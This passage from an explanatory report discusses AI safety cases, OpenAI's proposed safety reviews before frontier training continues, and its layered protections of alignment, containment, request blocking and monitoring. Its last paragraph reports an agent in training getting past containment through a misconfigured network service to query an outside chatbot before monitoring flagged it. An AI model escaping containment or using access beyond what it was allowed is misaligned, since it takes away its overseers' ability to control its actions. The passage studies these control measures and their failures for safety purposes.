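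Reviewers can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt, but they can't use the rule to decide when that is reasonable. Often they will judge the doubt acceptable and describe confidence as "adequate". *Defeater Cards* recommends that reviewers write down why they dismissed each defeater and what they assumed, so that others can check the reasoning and reopen it if conditions change. A written reason seems more useful than a percentage when the doubt is about something nobody can sample, such as a bias that all judges share. Sampled failure rates should stay as numbers, with their assumptions listed as separate claims.

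### OpenAI's steps towards safety cases

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This partly answers the complaint that AI developers write safety cases only at the end. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it was still building towards. It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

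OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the safeguards for each stage from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞, the review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), containment, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research it depends mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff start using a model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment. The agent in the debate sketch never has that much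 access, so the sketch's argument that a few errors are tolerable wouldn't apply here.

Several layers are safer than one only if they don't all fail together. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got past containment through a misconfigured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since added two independent barriers and a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Monitoring caught this containment failure, but the incident gives no estimate of how often monitoring misses one.
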